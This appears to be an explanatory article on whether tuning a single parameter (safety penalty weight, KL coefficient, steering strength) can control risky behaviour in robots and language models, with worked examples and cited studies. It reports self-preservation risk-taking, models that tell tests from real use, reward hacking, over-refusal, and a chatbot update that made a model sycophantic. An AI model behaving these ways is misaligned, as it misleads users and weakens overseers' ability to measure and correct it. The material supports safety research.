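# Whether tuning one parameter can safely control a learned system's risky behaviour

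## What it means to control risk with one setting

A learned system, such as a chatbot or the controller of a walking robot, gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. No single line of code produces a harmful behaviour, so developers can't remove it by deleting one. Instead, they often pick one number that influences the system, such as the size of a penalty during training or the score at which a filter blocks a reply, and adjust it until the harmful behaviour becomes rare enough in tests. Whether the system is then safe depends on how the change affects the rest of its behaviour and on whether the tests resemble the conditions of use.

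### Learned systems in brief

Most learned systems today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI with more than 100 expert contributors, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the network processes a very large amount of text, images or other data. In fine-tuning, developers specialise it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not.

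The reward is a number, and training adjusts the weights to favour actions with higher reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A robot's actions are motor commands, while a language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and its situation is the text so far.

To choose a token, a language model passes the text through its layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which encode what the network has extracted from the text up to that point. From the last layer's activations the model computes one score z for every token in its vocabulary (engineers call these scores logits), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

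p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the score of "no" rises to 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. Because probabilities always add up to one, making one token more likely makes at least one other token less likely. Any adjustment therefore has side effects, and what matters is whether they are harmful.

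### The control parameter and its curve

The control parameter, k, is the number that a developer tunes while everything else stays fixed. The target hazard is the harmful behaviour that the developer wants to reduce. To find out how k affects the hazard, researchers run the system on the same test cases at several values of k, count how often the hazard occurs at each, and plot the rate against k. The plot is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. For language models, the rate is often the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils.

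A simple case comes from *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of the risky choices that language models make when their survival is threatened. The researchers multiplied a direction associated with self-preservation by a coefficient and added the result to the model's activations. Negative coefficients lowered the rate of risky choices below that of the unmodified model, and positive ones raised it. Large positive or negative coefficients could also affect the model's general performance, which measuring only the rate of risky choices would not have revealed.

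A dose-response curve also leaves out severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. A parameter that halves the number of harmful replies halves the risk only if the remaining replies are no worse than the ones that disappeared.

Developers can insert such a number at five places between the start of training and the final action:

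training objective → weights → activations → output probabilities → gate → action

| Where it acts | Control parameter | How the number enters |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | penalty weight λ | training maximises reward − λ × (measured cost of unsafe acts) |
| Training objective | KL coefficient β | training maximises reward − β × (distance from a reference policy) |
| Weights | update scale s | W + s × ΔW, where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights W |
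| Activations | steering coefficient c | h + c × v, where v is a fixed direction in the activations h |
| Output probabilities | temperature T | softmax of z / T instead of z |
| Gate in front of actions | threshold τ | an action goes ahead only if its risk score is below τ |

The distance in the second row is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the coefficient on this divergence rises during fine-tuning whenever a separate safety model predicts harm. A gate can also use something other than a score. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses a whole number to set how many rival readings of a spoken or written instruction a robot controller must satisfy at once. If no controller can satisfy them all, the software returns none.

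These places are more alike than the table suggests. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote fine-tuning updates and activation steering as versions of one formula with one multiplier. They then measured how the multiplier affected the model's leaning towards a target concept and its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer. The curves had similar shapes for all the methods. As the multiplier grew, the leaning changed almost in proportion at first and later levelled off, while the ability to answer was best near zero and declined on both sides. Most of their tests concerned attributes such as sentiment and style, so we can't yet conclude much about dangerous content.

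A larger value can mean less caution. A higher temperature makes a language model's choices more random, and a higher threshold lets more actions through the gate. Settings are easier to compare if every scale runs in the same direction, with k = 0 meaning no intervention and a larger k meaning a stronger one.

### Four conditions for a safe setting

A developer who calls a value of k safe is making four claims:

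1. Raising k to this value lowers the target hazard.
2. The dose-response curve is monotone over the range in use: more k never brings the hazard back.
3. No other hazard passes its own limit.
4. The rates measured in tests also hold in use.

The safe range is the set of values of k that meet every limit and still let the system do its job. The limits come from outside the experiment. NIST does not prescribe them because, it says, acceptable risk depends on the application, the law and the organisation that bears the risk.

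Lowering the target hazard is often the easy part. *TRACE* (2026), a study of steering for safer text generation, tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on 200 harmful responses in each of six settings. Attack success fell as strength rose in all six.

Monotonicity matters because nobody can test every value. If the curve only falls, a developer can test the two ends of an interval and know that every value in between gives a rate between the two. Otherwise, an untested value may be worse than both of its tested neighbours. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated walker, with a safety filter between the learned policy and the walker's actions. With one of the filter's parameters set to 0.5, the walker earned a high return of 3,405 but had a violation rate of 84.5%. At 0.7, the policy collapsed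 to a mean return of about 26, and the filter intervened 85% of the time. At 0.9, it was stable. A developer who had stopped at 0.7 would have concluded that raising the parameter makes the policy fail. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran each variant with only one random seed, and a second run at 0.7 might have gone better.

The shape of the curve also depends on what one measures. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that, as the steering coefficient grows, most individual tokens become more likely up to a peak and then less likely. The overall probability of the concept those tokens express keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven real models mostly matched these results. A developer who tracked a behaviour by counting a few associated words could therefore see the count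 fall while the behaviour became more common.

Changing the setting can also create other hazards as side effects. With language models, the most familiar is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. In *BarrierSteer* (2026), a stronger correction generally made models harder to trick into harmful answers, but it could also increase over-refusal or make the models less useful. The link between two hazards can be much less obvious. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), steering the language model Qwen-14B on power-seeking raised its attack success rate by 9.85 percentage points. The European Union's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the requirement that every hazard stay within its limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must reduce both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall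 remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, so a low average does not excuse an unacceptable risk from one hazard.

Even a carefully measured curve cannot establish how the system will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict risk in the world. NIST likewise warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. One reason is that users send requests that no tester thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, in which case the curve describes only how the model behaves under test.

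A safe value may not carry over even from one laboratory model to another. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), researchers steered two sizes of a code-writing model towards a chosen programming language. They called a steering coefficient safe if it worked on every prompt meant for that language and on no control prompt. The largest safe value for the smaller model was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. For the larger model it was 0 for Rust and 2 for both PHP and C#. This test concerned programming languages rather than harm, but a setting for a harmful behaviour has to pass the same kind of test. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that steering cut unsafe outputs by an average of 40.8% on one 7-billion-weight model, which kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general tests. A second model of similar size also became much safer but lost more of its ability, and a smaller one gained less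 safety. The best setting therefore depended on the model, and a developer who replaces the model has to measure the effects of the setting again.

### One number traces one curve

A graph can have one axis for each hazard rate. With two hazards, each value of k puts the system at a point on a plane, and with ten, at a point in ten-dimensional space. As k moves from its lowest to its highest value, the point traces a curve, and the developer can choose only points on that curve. The limits on the hazard rates form a box, and a safe setting exists only if part of the curve lies inside it.

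An invented example with two hazards makes this concrete. Let k run from 0 to 1, and let the rates be

A(k) = 0.20(1 − k)

B(k) = 0.01 + 0.15k²

A is the target hazard, such as harmful replies, and it falls in a straight line from 20% to zero. B is an off-target effect, such as refusals that leave a user in danger without help, and it rises slowly at first and then faster.

| k | Hazard A | Hazard B |
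|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.50 | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 16.0% |

Suppose the operator accepts at most 5% each of A and B. For A, 0.20(1 − k) ≤ 0.05 requires k ≥ 0.75. For B, 0.01 + 0.15k² ≤ 0.05 requires k ≤ 0.52. No value of k meets both limits, and finer tuning cannot help because the gap between 0.52 and 0.75 comes from the curves themselves. Minimising A + B doesn't help either, because the minimum is at k = 0.67, where A is 6.7% and B is 7.7%, both above 5%.

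If the operator instead accepts a 10% rate of hazard B, the condition becomes 0.15k² ≤ 0.09, or k ≤ 0.77, which leaves a very narrow safe range between 0.75 and 0.77. If real users triggered hazard A slightly more often than the testers did, so that its rate started from 23% instead of 20%, A would need k ≥ 0.78 and no setting would be safe. A developer who had tested honestly and chosen 0.76 would then exceed the limit for A without having changed anything.

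Both curves in this example are monotone, which keeps the search simple. A sets a minimum acceptable k and B sets a maximum, so a safe range exists if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. A non-monotone curve can split the acceptable values into separate ranges, in which case two safe values do not guarantee that the values between them are safe.

The same conflict has appeared in experiments. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) tested steering on models that read both images and text, using one fixed strength for all inputs. A strength of 0.25 made the models only marginally safer. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 reduced attack success substantially on every safety benchmark, but the models refused more and became severely less useful. The paper reports a better trade-off when the strength was set separately for each input according to a predicted risk score. This avoids the single trade-off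 curve, but showing that the method is safe then requires evidence that the score is accurate.

Developers who keep one fixed value can search for it under explicit limits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose finding the largest strength at which the model has not yet degenerated, and then searching below it for the value that best expresses the wanted concept while a measure of general quality stays within a set limit. The TRACE researchers followed a rule of this kind. They went above their default strength of 0.5 only if attack success fell and four limits held, one of which was that no more than 20 of 200 originally safe responses dropped below a basic standard of text quality. All four limits concern the quality or extent of the edited text, so none would detect a rise in some other harm. The rule also applies only to moves above the default, so 0.5 stays in place when both stronger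 settings fail.

### Why developers still want a single setting

One setting can fail in all these ways, so its appeal is mostly practical. Fine-tuning takes a great deal of human labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Changing a steering coefficient, a temperature or a threshold takes one edit to a running system, plus the tests. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call activation steering attractive because it is "lightweight (no retraining)". It is also reversible, because a developer who finds an unexpected side effect can restore exactly the original model within minutes by setting the steering coefficient back to zero.

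A single number is also easy to audit. The developer can write down the value, the curves and the limits, and an outsider can rerun the same tests at the same value. This fits rules like those in the European Commission text, which require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that developers mostly choose steering strengths by ad hoc tuning, so an auditor would find the number on record without a reason for it.

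Parameters that act on the training objective have fewer of these advantages. A penalty weight or KL coefficient affects the system only during training, so each new value requires another training run, and measuring ten points on the dose-response curve requires ten. Resetting the parameter to zero after training doesn't change the finished policy.

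## The weight of a safety penalty in reinforcement learning

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily training penalises unsafe behaviour. Researchers have studied it mostly on simulated robots, where they can measure collisions and speeding exactly, and more recently on language models, where another model has to estimate the harm.

### A limit turned into a price

Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and incurs cost when it hits something. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart and puts a limit on the cost:

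maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) its average reward per run, C(π) its average cost per run, and d the limit that the operator sets. The technical name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms can maximise only a single quantity, so developers usually fold the limit into the objective:

maximise R(π) − λC(π)

The weight λ converts units of cost into units of reward. When an algorithm searches for the λ that keeps cost within its limit, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

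Suppose the robot can learn two policies. The fast one has reward 10 and cost 0.30, and the slow one has reward 6 and cost 0.02. The cost limit is 0.10.

| λ | Fast: 10 − 0.30λ | Slow: 6 − 0.02λ | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | fast |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5.8 | fast |
| 14.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | tie |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.6 | slow |

Below λ ≈ 14.3, the fast policy scores higher, but its cost is three times the limit. Above that, the slow policy scores higher and uses only a fifth of the allowed cost. The operator would do better to run the fast policy on about 29% of trips and the slow one on the rest, for a cost of exactly 0.10 and a reward of about 7.1. But no value of λ selects this mix over all others. At the switching point, the two policies tie with each other and with every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit.

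The switching point also depends on the units. If an engineer records each collision as 100 instead of 1, the costs become 30 and 2, the limit becomes 10, and the switch happens at λ ≈ 0.143. The robot and its dangers haven't changed, but a weight of 10, which was too small before, is now 70 times the switching value.

The dose-response curve does have one reassuring property: the cost of the best policy never rises with λ. Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂. Because π₁ is best at λ₁ and π₂ is best at λ₂,

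R(π₁) − λ₁C(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − λ₁C(π₂)

R(π₂) − λ₂C(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − λ₂C(π₁)

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so C(π₁) ≥ C(π₂). The proof covers only the cost that the penalty measures, so other hazards can still increase. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, which real training only approximates.

### When a suitable weight exists

Duality theory explains when a search over λ can replace the constrained problem. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) over all policies. Every policy within the limit has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so the added term never lowers its score, and D(λ) is at least the best reward that the limit allows. In the robot example, D(0) = 10, D(10) = 8, D(14.3) = 7.1 and D(20) = 7.6. The lowest of these bounds, 7.1, equals the reward of the best mix. When the lowest bound equals the best allowed reward, strong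 duality holds, meaning the duality gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that this is generally true in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits. The result is surprising because the constrained problem isn't convex, so a search could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. The search over multipliers is always convex, with only one dimension per limit. The paper also shows that hand-picked weights and explicit limits lead to the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost. It warns, however, that the theorem does not make every problem solvable. For neural-network policies, the gap is at best approximately zero, and that requires a flexible enough network.

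Finding the right multiplier doesn't guarantee the right policy, because of the tie at the switching point. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on the same theorem but gives a simple example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. Its remedy is to include the current multipliers in what the policy observes and keep updating them while the policy runs. The robot would then speed up while its recent record was good and slow down after collisions, achieving the mix over time.

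The theorem also assumes that the environment follows fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must meet their limits for every probability in a range, and gives a counterexample with a duality gap above zero. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. A developer who wants a guarantee under uncertain conditions can therefore find the best multiplier and still miss the best safe policy.

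### Why a fixed weight has to be large, and how large

Some penalties avoid the tie. One option is to charge only for the excess over the limit:

maximise R(π) − κ × max(0, C(π) − d)

In the robot example, any κ above 14.3 makes the 29% mix the unique best choice, because extra speed incurs no penalty up to the limit, and beyond it the penalty outweighs the gain. The developer therefore only has to exceed a threshold, not find an exact value. If the penalty squares the excess instead, training also settles on a mix, but one slightly over the limit, by about 7.1/κ in this example. A weight of 100 gives a cost of 0.171 and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.107. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, proved that a squared penalty of this kind leads to a final policy that is close to optimal and close to the limit. They studied exploration,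 where the agent should visit as many different situations as possible, rather than the pursuit of a reward.

Even if any weight above a threshold is enough, developers avoid very large ones. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains why. An algorithm estimates from a limited number of runs how a change in the policy will affect the cost, and a large weight multiplies the errors in that estimate along with the signal. A poorly tuned weight gives either an overly cautious policy or one that repeatedly exceeds the cost limit.

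*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) works out how large the penalty must be for a system that must never enter certain failure states. Its objective adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, as many modern algorithms do to encourage exploration. The best policy under such a bonus is a softmax over the values of the actions, so it gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure. A finite penalty therefore can't make the policy perfectly safe. The paper uses a weaker standard, calling a policy δ-safe if, wherever failure is still avoidable, each action that would make it inevitable has a probability of at most δ.

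They proved that for every δ > 0 there is a threshold p* such that the best policy is δ-safe for every penalty above p*. If δ is small enough, always taking that policy's most probable action is completely safe. This is the strongest positive result for a fixed penalty, because it holds for all larger values. It applies to the best policy, which may not be the one training finds, in systems with finitely many states and actions and predictable dynamics.

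The theorem's threshold depends on the rewards, the entropy bonus and the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the penalty arrives only at the moment of failure, the size needed can grow exponentially with the time between the fatal action and the failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for 37% of its size, so it must be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one. After 500 steps it counts for 0.66% and must be about 150 times as large. A developer can shorten the delay by penalising warning signs, such as a tilt from which the robot can't recover, instead of waiting for the fall.

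Safety also depends on the entropy bonus. In a small grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that policies became safer as the penalty rose and less safe as the bonus rose, and that a large enough bonus overcame any fixed penalty. Raising the bonus to improve exploration can therefore make a penalty inadequate even if it had passed its tests. When the penalty was sufficient, though, policies trained with more entropy withstood stronger random disturbances in a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, although some of the hoppers learned to stand still. Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very high penalty can cause numerical instability when a neural network estimates the values.

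A fixed penalty can be too strong for one task and too weak for another. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on HASARD, a set of video-game-like tasks in which an agent acts on camera images. One baseline subtracted a cost penalty from the reward without adapting the penalty's weight. On the hardest level of the task Remedy Rush, the penalty stopped useful activity, and the baseline earned a reward of 0.01, against 53.16 for an agent trained without any penalty. On the same level of Detonator's Dilemma, which has the same cost limit of 5, the penalty was too weak to enforce the limit, and the baseline reached a cost of 19.79.

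### Multipliers that adjust themselves

The usual alternative is to let the algorithm find λ during training. After each round it measures the cost of the current policy and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. While the policy breaks the limit, C − d is positive and λ rises. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls and training can pursue more reward. The developer now sets the limit, which has a meaning outside the algorithm, instead of the weight.

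Applying the update to the delivery robot with η = 10, and assuming for simplicity that training finds the best policy in every round, shows the drawback. Each round with the fast policy raises λ by 2, and each round with the slow one lowers it by 0.8. Starting from zero, the multiplier takes eight rounds of over-limit driving to pass 14.3. After that it never settles:

16.0 → 15.2 → 14.4 → 13.6 → 15.6 → 14.8 → 14.0 → 16.0

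The fast policy is in use only at 13.6 and 14.0, so it drives in two of the seven rounds, or 29%. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.10. The algorithm has found the best mix, but only as an average over training. The policy the developer saves at the end is either three times over the limit or needlessly slow. Wolf and colleagues make the same objection to earlier guarantees for constrained exploration, which bound the average over all training rounds. Safe rounds can cancel out violations in other rounds, and averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't produce a meaningful policy.

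In real training, the policy changes gradually, so it lags behind the multiplier, which itself responds only to past violations. The policy stays unsafe while λ is small. By the time it becomes safe, λ has grown too large, and the policy is overcautious until λ comes down again. Solving for λ exactly wouldn't fix this. For a fixed policy, as Yu and colleagues point out, the multiplier's objective is linear in λ, so the exact solution is zero when the cost is just under the limit and the maximum allowed value when the cost is just over it.

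Belouadah and colleagues trace part of the overshooting to the shape of the cost. A small change in the policy alters the cost a great deal in some regions and hardly at all in others, but a standard multiplier gives the penalty the same weight in both. Their method temporarily adds to that weight whenever the limit is broken, in proportion to the size of the violation and by less where the cost is steep. The added weight disappears as soon as the policy is safe, so the method leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

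The new method was tested on nine simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In five, robots had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and in four they had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 25 throughout, and each method ran with five random seeds. The new method's average cost stayed below 25 in all nine tasks. PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm with an ordinary multiplier, finished above the limit in four, two of them by less than one unit. The gain in reward was less consistent. On the HalfCheetah task, the new method scored 2,008, while at least three other methods that also met the limit scored more than 2,700. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that the new method consistently achieved the best returns on the movement tasks.

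The method also brings back a number to tune, the strength of the extra push, which was set to 0.85 for the movement tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. Unlike a raw penalty weight, this number has a fixed range, from 0 to 1, and a plain meaning. Higher values return the policy to the limit faster but temporarily give up more reward.

Yu and colleagues replaced the update with a formula that computes λ in each round. The formula has a single smooth optimum, so λ does not jump between zero and the maximum. It adds the average cost of recent runs to a weighted average that counts runs with a high penalised reward more heavily, and λ becomes positive when the sum exceeds the limit. If every run had the same cost, the penalty would begin when that cost passed half the limit, so the algorithm can react before any violation.

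They compared it with PPO-Lag on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Walker2d, again with a cost limit of 25:

| | PPO-Lag | New update |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: share of updates over the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% |
| Ant: average overshoot | 3.25 | 0.18 |
| Ant: average change in λ per update | 0.0075 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d: share of updates over the limit | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Walker2d: average overshoot | 4.90 | 1.41 |
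| Walker2d: average change in λ per update | 0.0115 | 0.1154 |

The smoothed multiplier λ moved about ten times as much per update as the ordinary one, so the improvement came from a quicker and earlier response rather than a steadier λ. On Ant, a variant that began penalising only at the limit exceeded it in 52.9% of updates, compared with 24.8% for one that always began at half the limit, which suggests how much the early start contributed. Adapting the starting point to the current cost reduced the figure further, to 6.7%. The new update and PPO-Lag reached almost the same final reward on Ant, about 3,200.

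On HASARD, the new update was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers used archived baseline results instead of rerunning the baselines. Their theorem guarantees that the algorithm reaches the exact optimum if one of its settings matches a value computed from the optimal multiplier, but nobody knows that multiplier in advance. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, the new method still exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates.

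### What an average limit permits

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be dangerous in particular places. Suppose each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost and the limit is an average of 25 per run. The limit allows 25 steps inside hazards in every run, but it also allows nine clean runs followed by one with 250 such steps, and a single λ gives both the same total penalty.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, put the limit on each state instead of the average, so the robot must be safe from every starting position. Each of the infinitely many states then has its own constraint and needs its own multiplier. Adding up all the violations and penalising the sum with one λ would weight violations in every state equally. They argue that the resulting policy is usually too cautious where the robot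 is safe and still unsafe where the danger is. Earlier work had therefore trained a neural network that takes a state as input and returns a multiplier for it.

A multiplier that a network sets for each state oscillates even more than a single number. When the network raises the multiplier for a hazardous state, it also raises it for similar states that are safe. When the policy changes and visits different states, the network can lose penalties that are still needed for some hazards. Zhang and colleagues added a squared penalty that responds to a violation at once, before the multiplier has adjusted. They also computed a target multiplier for each state and trained the network to match it, instead of nudging the network's weights in the direction of the violations.

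The method was tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five random seeds, against seven other algorithms. Averaged over the last tenth of training, it had the best combination of high reward and low cost, and its training curves fluctuated less than those of the earlier multiplier network. The paper presents these results as plots, without a table of final scores. Unlike a single λ, the learned multiplier can vary with the robot's position and speed. Maps of the multiplier show that as the robot moves faster, it rises around an obstacle, because the robot needs more room to brake, and falls inside the obstacle, because the robot leaves sooner.

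The method's guarantee depends on the assumptions that reward and cost have a convenient curved shape as functions of the policy and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly. The experiments used a looser version of the rule, with a small tolerance of 0.1 by default, because the strict version made the policies too conservative.

### Multipliers for language models

A robot's collisions are easy to count, but the harm in a chatbot's reply can't be counted directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a reward model on human judgements to predict how good a reply is, then reinforce the language model's high-scoring replies. A reward model trained on overall preferences combines helpfulness and harmlessness in unknown proportions.

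In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and a cost model on the harmlessness ratings. They trained the language model to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, using a multiplier on the cost that rose while the limit was exceeded. After three rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. When they fixed the weight on the cost instead, very small weights sacrificed harmlessness, very large ones sacrificed helpfulness, and moderate ones still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. Models of that size are far behind current systems, so the result matters mainly as the origin of the method.

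Later work has addressed the same weaknesses that appear with robots. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the oscillation by computing the best multiplier λ before training the model. This is possible because the objective includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which gives the bound D(λ) a smooth formula with no ties. Training then uses that fixed λ.

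In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) described a problem with average limits that they call safety compensation, in which a model can meet the limit by being extremely cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others. Their method does not let a safe reply to one prompt offset an unsafe reply to another, much as with the limits that Zhang and colleagues set for individual states.

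None of these methods controls a harm that the cost model does not measure. A well-documented accident of this sort outside the laboratory involved no safety penalty. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

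OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and says that their relative weighting shapes the models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This could happen without any change to the weight on the primary signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest reply scores higher. If training adds user ratings with weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57. As with the two driving policies, the weights alone don't show where behaviour will change.

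OpenAI's explanation does not come from a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company has not published the weights or shown how sycophancy varied with them. But its tests show why the change was released. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so there was no rate to compare with a limit. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

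## The coefficient that keeps a trained policy near its starting model

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises any departure from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model as it stood just before reinforcement learning. Unlike a penalty weight λ, it does not require the developer to name or measure the harm. Developers hope that a policy close to an acceptable model can't do much damage, even if the reward is wrong.

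### From the penalty to the policy

In RLHF, the reward r is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of two replies, usually both from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Far from that data, the scores are less reliable, and training favours the highest ones whether they are right or wrong. Reward hacking means scoring well in this way without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

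Training therefore maximises

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here x is a complete reply to a given prompt. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. In practice, algorithms apply the penalty token by token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 5%, the penalty for choosing that token is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β.

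The best policy has an exact formula. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. There, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If one output's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. A very large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If a developer caps the divergence instead of penalizing it, the solution has the same form, with β as the Lagrange multiplier of the cap.

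An output with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. This gives language models very little protection, because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every text has some chance of appearing.

### A flawed output that nobody has seen

Suppose that one output in a million from the starting model is flawed, perhaps a string of formatting marks that the reward model mistakes for an excellent answer. Its learned reward is 30, while ordinary outputs have reward 1. With p = 10⁻⁶, its share under the best policy is

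p × exp(29/β) / (1 − p + p × exp(29/β))

At β = 5 the exponential is about 330, so the share is 0.03%. At β = 2 the exponential is about 2 million, so the share is 66%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an erroneous reward of 60.

| β | Share if the flawed reward is 30 | Share if it is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 99.7% |
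| 2 | 66% | over 99.9% |

An operator who accepts at most 1% flawed outputs needs β ≥ 3.1 in the first case and β ≥ 6.4 in the second. A β of 5 is well within the limit in the first case but gives 12 times the accepted rate of flawed outputs in the second. The safe β therefore depends on an error that nobody has observed, and the developer can't easily find out which case applies. It would take about 3 million samples from the starting model to have a 95% chance of seeing the flawed output even once.

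In this example, a larger β always means fewer flawed outputs, but it also preserves more of the starting model's harmful behaviour. Suppose 10% of the starting model's replies are harmful, and the reward model correctly scores them 4 points below ordinary replies. Reducing that rate to 1% requires β ≤ 1.7, but limiting the hidden flaw requires β ≥ 3.1, so no value of β meets both limits.

### Measuring over-optimisation

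Over-optimisation is the point in training at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

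They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

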